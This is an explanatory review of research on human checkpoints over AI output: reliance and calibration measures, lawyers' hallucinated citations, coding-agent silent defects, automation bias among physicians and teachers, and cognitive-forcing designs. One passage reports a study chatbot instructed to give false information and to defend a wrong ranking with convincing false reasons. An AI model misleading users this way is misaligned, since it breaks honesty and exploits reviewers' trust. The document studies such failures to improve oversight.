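# Human checkpoints and verification in AI-assisted work: effects on calibration and reliance

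## Human checkpoints, reliance and calibration: definitions and measures

A human checkpoint is a point in a workflow where a person must review, approve or correct an AI system's output before the work continues. Examples include a doctor confirming a suggested diagnosis and a programmer reading generated code before adding it to a product. The checkpoint succeeds when the person lets correct output through and stops incorrect output. Research on checkpoints therefore focuses on reliance, meaning the use of an AI output in one's own decision or work, and on calibration, the match between how confident a person is and how often they are right.

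Lawyers' checks on AI-drafted documents are unusually visible to the public. In April 2026 the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell told a bankruptcy judge that an emergency motion it had filed contained invented or incorrect citations and misquoted authorities. Opposing counsel had found the errors, some of which were "hallucinations", false but plausible material generated by an AI system. The firm's compulsory training tells lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* prints passages from the firm's letter, in which it admits that the lawyers on this motion did not follow its AI policy and that a separate review of legal citations also missed the errors.

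A human checkpoint has four parts: a trigger, the material the reviewer sees, the action the reviewer must take, and a procedure for handling rejections.

The trigger is the event that makes a review compulsory. At Sullivan & Cromwell it was the use of AI, which works only if everyone on the team knows which passages came from the tool. Florida's Supreme Court made filing the trigger in May 2026, when it amended the state's court rules to require verification that the authorities cited in filings "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Scales of autonomy grade how much a system may do before a person must act, so they are in effect schemes for placing triggers.

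How much a reviewer can see depends partly on how long they have to look. In a Delaware federal case, local counsel signed a brief containing AI errors that he said he had received at the last minute, which left him little chance to check it. He took responsibility for the errors anyway. The judge found that he and two other lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but fined only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

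The required act can be anything from a click to a day's reading, and different acts catch different errors. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, matches each type of error to the check that catches it. A database lookup exposes a case that does not exist. Only a careful reading shows that a real case fails to support the point, and it takes a citator, a service that tracks later rulings, to show that a court has overturned it. To catch a weak argument, such as a needless concession, the reviewer must know the client and the case. The South Korean lawyer 정 (Jeong, 2026), in *AI가 지어낸 오류, 미검증 책임 따른다*, argues that an organisation should define for each review point who checks what, against which source and how thoroughly, and should give that person real power to send work back or stop it. On this view, an approve button alone leaves the organisation worse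 off, because it creates the appearance of a review that nobody carried out.

Rejecting flawed work does not by itself correct it. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the defendants pointed out fabricated quotations in the plaintiffs' brief, and the plaintiffs' counsel filed a corrected version the next day. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

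Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about hallucinated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives its total in November 2026 as 2,334 cases, with 462, 435 and 376 in the first three quarters of the year. Charlotin credits the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and thinks the number is small, all things considered. According to Hicks, more than 800 of the cases involve licensed lawyers; most of the rest involve people representing themselves. But the database includes only errors that someone caught after filing and that a court then wrote about. Nobody knows how many false citations lawyers removed before filing, or how many sound ones they removed by mistake, so there is no way to tell how well lawyers check.

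### Early work on people and automation

The problem predates current AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described it in process plants, where operators monitored automatic controllers. Engineers install the controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge also asked on what basis the operator should accept or refuse decisions that were automated because human judgement was not good enough. She cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could sustain attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happened. The classic remedy was to make operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers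 without noticing what they are.

The field takes its vocabulary from the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley, who in 1997 distinguished the use of automation from its misuse (overreliance), disuse (neglect) and abuse. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without regard for how that affects human performance. Parasuraman and Riley argued that disuse commonly results from false alarms, which designers make more likely when they set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is.

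Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, separated trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, since an operator may trust a system and still lack the time to switch it on. They used the word calibration for the fit between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and it leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours while relying on a faulty navigation system. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's capability, and it leads to disuse, as among paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Lee and See also described resolution, the degree to which trust rises and falls with differences in capability, so that someone with poor resolution trusts a good system and a bad one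 about equally.

### Four outcomes

Later research on AI kept the emphasis on behaviour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as behaviour, whatever the person feels about the system. In the simplest setting, the AI gives an answer that is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, underreliance is rejecting a right one, and appropriate reliance is accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

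Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and a reviewer checks every answer. Since each question has only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one gives the right one.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80) | 76, appropriate | 4, underreliance |
| AI wrong (20) | 12, overreliance | 8, appropriate |

The overreliance rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The underreliance rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%. The final answers are right on 76 + 8 = 84 questions. In general, if the AI's accuracy is *a*, the overreliance rate *o* and the underreliance rate *u*, then

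final accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

A 60% overreliance rate looks bad, so the organisation might respond with a stricter checkpoint that makes reviewers more suspicious. Suppose the reviewers now catch 12 of the 20 errors but also overturn 12 correct answers.

| Checkpoint | Overreliance | Underreliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Lenient | 60% | 5% | 84% |
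| Strict | 40% | 15% | 80% |

Under strict review, overreliance falls by a third, but final accuracy also falls, to exactly that of someone who accepts every AI answer without checking. Because right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one here, one percentage point of underreliance lowers accuracy as much as four points of overreliance. This ratio rises as the AI becomes more accurate. If the lenient reviewer, who improved on the weaker AI's accuracy, used an AI that is right 95% of the time and kept the same error rates, final accuracy would drop to about 92%.

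Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but some often do more harm than others. In a legal brief, an invented case can bring sanctions, while removing a sound citation may only make the argument slightly less persuasive. With the numbers above, the strict checkpoint lets through four fewer AI errors but overturns eight more right answers, so it is the better choice if accepting an error is more than twice as harmful as losing a right answer. Judging a claim that a design "reduces overreliance" therefore requires the underreliance rate and some idea of how harmful each kind of mistake is.

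### What the person thought first

Acceptance is also ambiguous because a reviewer who accepts an answer may have deferred to the AI or reached the same answer alone. To tell these apart, experimenters record the person's own answer, show them the AI's, then record their final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found a stepwise procedure like this in 20. Each of the three judgements can be right or wrong, which gives eight possible sequences, and researchers disagree about what to call them. If the person and the AI make the same mistake and the person sticks to it, an older convention counts this as overreliance. A newer one excludes the case because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains, researchers cannot infer reliance when the person and the AI already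 agree.

The newer convention uses two rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps their own answer, out of those where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong. An ideal reviewer would score 100% on both.

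Suppose that the lenient reviewer, working alone, would have answered 78 questions correctly, 68 that the AI got right and 10 that it got wrong. The reviewer and the AI then disagree on 22 questions. The AI is right on 12 of these, and the reviewer switches to its answer on 8, a relative AI reliance of 67%. The AI is wrong on the other 10, and the reviewer keeps the right answer on 8, a relative self-reliance of 80%. Of the 12 AI errors that the reviewer accepted, only two involved giving up a right answer. In the other ten, the reviewer had made the same mistake as the AI.

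The overreliance rate therefore depends heavily on the denominator. This reviewer's rate is 60% of the AI's errors, 20% of the cases where only the AI was wrong, or under 3% of the cases where the reviewer started out right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment on teams answering questions with AI help, uses the last kind of denominator. It reports that AI advice misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially correct, and that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help. The 1.7% rate is not directly comparable with a 60% rate based on the AI's errors.

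Common measures of influence do not account for whether answers are correct. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's, and the switch fraction is the share of first answers that people change after seeing the AI's. For numerical estimates, weight of advice is the distance a person moves towards the AI's figure as a share of the gap between the two. Someone who starts at 40, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 55 has a weight of 0.75. A high weight can be good or bad, depending on whether the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the person's first one. Raees and Papangelis also criticise final accuracy, which 16 of their 22 studies report, because it does not show how the person reached the answer. They found that 20 of the studies recruited novices and 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, which is a reason for caution in applying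 the results to lawyers or doctors. Asking people for a first answer also changes the task, because it makes them think before they see the AI's.

Accept-or-reject measures are hard to apply to a drafted brief, because a lawyer may keep its argument, drop two citations and rewrite a paragraph. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that these measures require a single answer that is known to be true or false. They suggest measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the final version, or whether the user achieved their goal. One workable compromise is to treat each citation as an item. The four outcomes then apply to the citations, but the quality of the argument is not measured.

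### Calibration and sensitivity

Reviewers cannot give every item the same attention, so it matters whether they know when they are likely to be wrong. Under the definition in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a well-calibrated person who reports 70% confidence over many judgements is right on about 70% of them. The simplest measure of calibration is mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence.

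That average can hide errors that cancel out. Calibration error deals with this by sorting the answers into bands by confidence, taking the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each band, ignoring its sign, and averaging the gaps with each band weighted by its number of answers:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |confidenceᵦ − accuracyᵦ|.

Metacognitive sensitivity, a separate property, is how well a person's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under a curve that plots, for every possible confidence threshold, the share of right answers above the threshold against the share of wrong answers above it. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means that confidence carries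 no information.

Four reviewers each answer 100 questions and get 70 right:

| Reviewer | Confidence, and answers right at that confidence | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Calibration error | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 100 (70 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on 50 (45 right), 50% on 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| C | 90% on 50 (35 right), 50% on 50 (35 right) | 0 | 20 points | 0.50 |
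| D | 100% on 50 (45 right), 80% on 50 (25 right) | +20 points | 20 points | 0.74 |

Reviewer A is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity. If A has time to recheck half of the answers, A's confidence ratings don't help in choosing which ones, and a random half will contain about 15 of the 30 mistakes. B rechecks the 50 doubtful answers, which include 25 of the mistakes. D is badly overconfident but ranks the answers as well as B does, so rechecking D's 50 lowest-rated answers would also cover 25 mistakes. D's overconfidence makes it harder to decide whether to recheck anything, because D's lowest confidence rating is 80%.

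Sensitivity, as a measure of confidence, roughly corresponds to Lee and See's resolution, as a measure of trust. Koch cites an experiment with 301 participants in which longer explanations raised people's confidence in AI answers without improving their sensitivity, or how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Two standards of success

Evaluating a checkpoint requires a baseline. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a trial in which physicians judged heart sounds, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) propose two standards: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person alone.

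The right standard depends on what the organisation would do without the checkpoint. If it would let the AI run unreviewed, the reviewer and AI together should be more accurate than the AI alone. Otherwise the review takes time without improving accuracy, though the law may still require a responsible person. If a person would do the work unaided, the pair should be at least as accurate as that person. The lenient checkpoint meets both standards because the pair scores 84%, compared with 80% for the AI alone and 78% for the reviewer alone. The strict checkpoint only ties with the AI, so it meets only the second standard.

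Either standard is easy to meet under some conditions. A reviewer who accepts every AI output will do no worse than they would alone whenever the AI is more accurate than they are. If the AI's accuracy falls to 50%, a pair with 65% accuracy outperforms it, even if the reviewer would have done better alone. Complementarity, where the pair does better than either member alone, is more demanding because it rules out both cases.

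Even then, the pair may perform well below what was possible. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds a benchmark above the two baselines, which is the performance that an optimal combination of the person's information and the AI's would reach. In the worked example, someone who knew only the two answers to each question could do no better than side with the AI in all 22 disagreements, for 80% accuracy. Settling every disagreement correctly would give 90%. Getting from 80% to 90% requires some sign of who is right in a particular case, and a reviewer's confidence can provide it only if it has some sensitivity. The reviewer and the AI share the last ten errors, so these cause no disagreement, and finding them requires evidence from outside both.

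## What reviewers do when they check AI work, and where errors get through

To find and correct an error in AI output, a reviewer has to start a check, aim it at something that could really be wrong, produce evidence that would reveal the error, recognise what the evidence means, and fix the output. Reliance rates measure only the outcome of these five steps. A reviewer who never checked and one who saw proof of an error but misread it each count as a case of overreliance, though they need different help.

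Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, followed programmers through these steps. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some described actively carrying on a conversation with an AI without paying attention to the content, and some did not notice they had stopped checking until something visibly went wrong. One said that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

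The main experiment had 36 participants, most with intermediate Python skills. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that edits the program file itself. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it contained an obvious defect, which made the supplied tests fail and was pointed out in a comment. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, an error that triggers no warning and passes the existing checks. Participants' code had to pass the supplied tests before they could submit it, but they were warned in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functions. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent.

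Participants readily noticed the visible failures. Of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, they fixed 28, or 39%.

### Where the checks broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues coded each participant's messages, test runs and edits to find the point at which each check stopped.

| Step | Tasks that got this far | What happened in the tasks that stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Start a check beyond the supplied tests | 65 of 71 | 6 participants relied on the supplied tests alone |
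| Aim it at a risk in the task | 40 | 23 checks were generic |
| Produce evidence that would reveal the defect | 35 | 5 checks examined a different risk |
| Recognise the defect | 30 | 5 participants misread the evidence |
| Fix it | 26 | 4 repairs failed |

In the two tasks missing from the second row, participants fixed the defect by reading and editing the code directly, which brings the total to 28.

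Participants most often went wrong in choosing what to check. About 92% of the tasks included some extra check, but only 62% of those checks addressed a risk in the task. Each later step succeeded between 86% and 88% of the time. Requiring everyone to run an extra check would therefore have achieved little. If the six tasks without an extra check had received one, and those checks had gone as well as the rest, participants would have fixed two or three more defects. If the 23 generic checks had gone as well as the 40 relevant ones, participants would have fixed about 15 more. The second figure is optimistic, because the people who ran generic checks may also have been worse at reading the results.

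In one task, the agent had to write a function that calculates each member's total from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. Its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A generic check, such as rerunning the task's example or asking the agent to "check" its code, may not expose this error. Even a test aimed at a real risk can miss it. If a participant enters a cancelled charge, the total will be right, because the code should ignore cancellations. To think of a test that exposes the error, the participant has to consider what refunds should do. For example, if they enter a $50 charge and a $50 refund for the same member, the program returns $50 instead of zero.

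Participants caught this defect most often, in 9 of 12 tasks. The defect they caught least often, in 1 of 12, was in a function that merges overlapping classes in a timetable. The code also merged back-to-back classes, which a test could reveal only if one class ended exactly when the next began. Because detection rates varied so much between defects, the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Four of the six tasks began with faulty code, probably a higher rate than programmers usually meet, so participants may have been more suspicious than they would be at work.

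Reviewers can also check everything instead of choosing where to look. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing the marks, which takes at least as long as grading without the AI. Others started with tests that had zero or full marks and with unusual answers, because they expected the AI to do worst there, or with students who would fail on the AI's marks, where an error would do the most harm.

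Participants in the programming experiment got better at checking as it went on. They did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, although they started extra checks equally often in both. They improved most clearly at recognising defects that their own evidence had revealed, from 11 of 15 in the first round to 19 of 20 in the second. One participant said that an unexpected failure in the first round had made them think "there might be a trap in the questions". But everyone saw their results, so the improvement may have come from feedback, practice or both.

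### Confidence and other warning signs

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where a silent defect remained. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so the ratings had little metacognitive sensitivity: 4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second. A manager who sent work for a second review only when the programmer's confidence was 3 or lower would have caught nine of the 43 failures.

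Other measures distinguished success from failure better. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% versus 43%), which may reflect reading and thinking. Some of the extra time went to repairing the defect once they had found it, so requiring a minimum review time would not necessarily produce the same benefit. Eye movements and heart rate gave no reliable signal.

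Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were informative only when compared with their usual ratings. The sixteen people who fixed one of their silent defects and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. But people who generally rated themselves high did not check more than people who rated themselves low.

Overall, seeing a visible failure first did not make participants more careful with later work. They fixed about four in ten silent defects whether the visible failure came before or after. But the order of the tasks did seem to matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

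Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that people's renewed vigilance fades after a single success, but call the evidence suggestive. The two groups had only 12 and six people and faced different mixes of tasks, although the difference between them remained after adjusting for task difficulty. The size of the drop is another reason for doubt. If vigilance had just worn off, performance should have returned to around 40%, the rate among people who had not yet seen a failure in that round. It fell to 9%, which would mean that one correct task after a failure left people much less careful than if they had seen no failure at all. Chance may well explain part of the drop.

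### Overreliance in the logs

The programmers' tasks had right answers, and the researchers knew what each defect was. Organisations usually have no right answers to check everyday writing and planning against, so it would be useful to detect overreliance from the way someone works. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in the browser logs of 77 people, recruited from two universities, who worked with a chatbot instructed to give false information.

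Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's ranking was wrong, its account of the article contained 11 planted errors, and its travel advice contained 20. For the article and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that appeared in the participant's final work. For the survival task, they compared the participant's ranking with one made without the chatbot. They then used a clustering algorithm to group similar 10- to 60-second stretches of activity, and kept the groups that predicted overreliance in data held back for testing.

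Five patterns emerged:

- **Copying.** In trip planning, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at a time. People with low overreliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
- **Reading the task first.** In the article and travel tasks, people with low overreliance spent time early on scrolling through the instructions or source material without using the chatbot. Some reported that they had formed an outline or idea of their own before using its answers.
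- **Returning to the chatbot.** When ranking items, people with high overreliance went back to the chatbot's answer for each choice. Those with low overreliance read the answer, then completed the ranking on their own.
- **Editing.** In the article task, people with high overreliance scrolled broadly and pasted long passages at the end, while people with low overreliance went to particular places in the text and changed them.
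- **Hesitating, then accepting.** In the ranking task, some people with high overreliance paused for a long time, typed and deleted a question to the chatbot, and finally adopted its answer.

In the last pattern, people tried to check the AI's work but failed. They had doubts and raised them with the AI that had made the error, which had instructions to defend its ranking with convincing false reasons. Several of the programmers did something similar when they asked the coding agent to test its own work. An agent can write useful tests, but a person who doesn't know what the tests cover can't tell what remains unchecked.

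These patterns are not ready to be used as warning signs of overreliance. Most appeared in only one of the three tasks, and some came from few people (nine for the hesitation pattern and seven for the high-overreliance version of returning to the chatbot). The researchers also gave every stretch of activity the participant's score for the whole task, so the analysis cannot show that an error got through during a particular behaviour. They set time limits that made the tasks hard to finish without the chatbot, which itself encourages copying. In ordinary work, frequent copying could mean that the AI's text is good.

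### Experts who see wrong advice

Knowledge of the subject should help with the steps where the programmers failed, since experts know what tends to go wrong and what an error looks like. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the sample included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. If knowledge of the work helps reviewers catch errors, any loss of skill through reliance on AI would also weaken review.

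Most evidence on experts comes from medicine, where researchers study automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment with image-reading AI, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had made it up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

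| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on doctors' diagnoses, Sánchez (2026) cautions against applying these numbers to hospitals, because the suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and the readings had no consequences for patients. The study also compares accuracy with right suggestions to accuracy with wrong ones, so the difference combines the help from good suggestions with the harm from bad ones. Measuring the harm alone would require a comparison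 with radiologists who had no suggestions.

Two smaller studies compared reviewers' work with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined scans of brain arteries both ways. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 63% unremarkable when working alone and 23% when they saw the AI's mark. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the study gives some reason to think that expertise protects against false alarms but cannot show that experts are immune.

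In the other study, which Sánchez summarises, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI failed to flag when they worked unaided, and 39% when they used the AI. A missing flag resembles a silent defect, because nothing on the screen prompts the reader to look again. This study was also small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the image set with AI errors.

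In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested diagnosis, which takes broader judgement than reading an image. Their randomised trial ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians, all registered in Pakistan, who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the advice unaltered, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to MedPath's registry entry for the trial, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the researchers planned to make the errors subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor.

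Graders scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%, a difference of 11.6 percentage points, or 14.0 after statistical adjustment. Accuracy on the first-choice diagnosis was 90.5% with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors, a difference of 14.4 points, or 18.3 after adjustment.

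These averages cover all six cases, though only three contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the raw difference in reasoning scores on the flawed cases was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the advice, so some physicians never saw it. AI errors still affected these physicians even though they had taken a course on AI. Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the team tested signals of how reliable the advice was.

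### Is the problem AI, or wrong advice?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that a result like this shows the effect of wrong information in general, and that physicians might have done just as badly with the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, uses the difference in scores between the two groups as the measure of automation bias. But the groups differed in whether their advice was correct, and both believed it came from ChatGPT, so the design doesn't isolate a response to machines.

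*Do as AI say* (2021) supports the objection with a better test, which kept the advice the same and changed only its stated source. Physicians looked at chest X-rays together with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate under either label. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but less specialised physicians did not.

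Labels can matter, however. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) used the same materials but gave only correct advice. Physicians made more accurate diagnoses when the advice was labeled as coming from AI than when it was labeled as coming from a human radiologist. They were more willing to use advice with the AI label, which helped because the advice was correct but would do harm if it were wrong.

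Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or to an AI system. The proposed mark was always three points off. Some teachers saw an exercise with four of five answers correct, for which 5 was too harsh and 8 was fair. Others saw one with only one correct answer, for which 5 was too lenient and 2 was fair. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured its distance from the fair one.

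When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. Their final marks were an average of 1.58 points from the fair mark with the AI label and 1.38 points with the human label. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the average distance under the human label. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the average distances were 1.81 points with the AI label and 1.93 with the human label, a difference that was not statistically significant. The estimate for lenient marks is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between the two situations.

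*Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Monash University's press release about the experiment, has a broader headline than this result supports, since the result applies only to harsh marks. Even for harsh marks, most of the gap between the teachers' marks and the fair mark had nothing to do with the label. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the mark still ended up almost halfway between the fair mark and the wrong one. Removing the label's effect completely, for example by persuading teachers to treat AI like a colleague, would therefore leave a gap of about 1.4 points. Some of that gap may reflect the teachers' own views on grading, because the experiment had no group without a proposed mark.

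The teachers also had far better evidence than most reviewers. A list next to the exercise stated whether each of the five answers was correct, so the first three steps of checking were already complete. The teachers only had to notice that the total did not match and change it. Many did not fully correct it, which suggests that evidence alone is not enough, although some of them may have seen the mark as a matter of judgement rather than addition.

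The reason the label mattered is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of its effect to teachers' belief that the AI was competent, but they asked about this belief only after the marking was done. They also report that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than a human colleague's, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The estimated effect was larger for teachers who were under 51, had higher degrees or were confident with technology, but the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers.

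On the evidence so far, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are largely right about the Qazi trial. Wrong advice misleads experts whatever its source, and an AI label can add to the effect or make no difference. The damage to a checkpoint is the same either way, but the remedy depends on the cause, because a warning that "this came from AI" addresses only the part of the problem that the label causes.

### Right advice that goes unused

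Most of these experiments tested how people respond to AI errors or wrong advice, so they provide little evidence about underreliance. One possible example of underreliance comes from a trial with no planted errors. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4, a model much weaker than today's, in addition to their usual reference sources. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

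The physicians with GPT-4 therefore gained almost nothing measurable from a system that did much better than they did. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, which would be underreliance. They may also have asked poor questions and never seen the suggestions that GPT-4 gave the researchers. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not test either explanation. To separate them, researchers would need to compare GPT-4's answers to each physician with what the physician then wrote.

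## Requiring people to think before they accept the AI's answer

The radiologists and teachers in the experiments above saw a proposed answer before forming their own. Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes a person think about the task before they can accept the AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors interrupt hasty judgements by using checklists, pausing before a diagnosis and explicitly ruling out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI-assisted decisions.

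The most direct version has five steps:

1. The person sees the case without the AI's answer.
2. They record their own answer.
3. The AI's answer appears.
4. If the two answers differ, the person has a reason to look again.
5. They record a final answer.

The order matters because of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or suggestion one sees. A reviewer who starts from the AI's answer may only ask whether it looks acceptable. Working out an answer first gives the reviewer something to compare the AI's answer with, so even a defect with no visible signs may show up as a disagreement between the two, unless the reviewer has made the same mistake.

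Buçinca and colleagues also draw on dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Designers often attach an explanation to each AI suggestion, hoping that people will study it and notice faulty reasoning. Studying explanations takes effort, so people tend to act on a general impression of the AI's competence instead. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe people as weighing this effort against its benefits. On their account, a forcing step works by making the effort compulsory.

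### Five variants

| Variant | What the person has to do |
|---|---|
| Answer first | Give an answer, see the AI's, then keep or change their own |
| Delayed AI answer | Wait with the case on screen until the AI's answer appears |
| AI answer on request | Click a button to see the AI's answer |
| Partial explanation | Work out the missing part of the AI's reasoning |
| Questions about the AI's plan | Answer a question about the AI's proposed steps before giving a verdict on its work |

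Only requiring people to answer first produces an independent judgement that someone can later compare with the AI's. Delaying the AI's answer gives people time to form a hypothesis, but they may spend that time looking at something else. The reason for showing advice only on request is evidence that unsolicited advice can provoke resistance when it contradicts a person's first idea. Questions about a plan may come after the person has seen the AI's draft, too late to keep them from anchoring on it.

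When the output is a long document or program, it is impractical for reviewers to produce their own answer before seeing the AI's, because they would have to do the whole job. They can outline an answer instead, which takes less work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe a study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which people learning to program reasoned through the structure of a solution before they saw the AI's code. This engaged the learners more effectively than the other techniques in the study.

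*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) accepts that withholding a recommendation pushes people to consider several options, but argues that the AI then explains only its own choice. A reviewer who favours another option gets no evidence for or against it.

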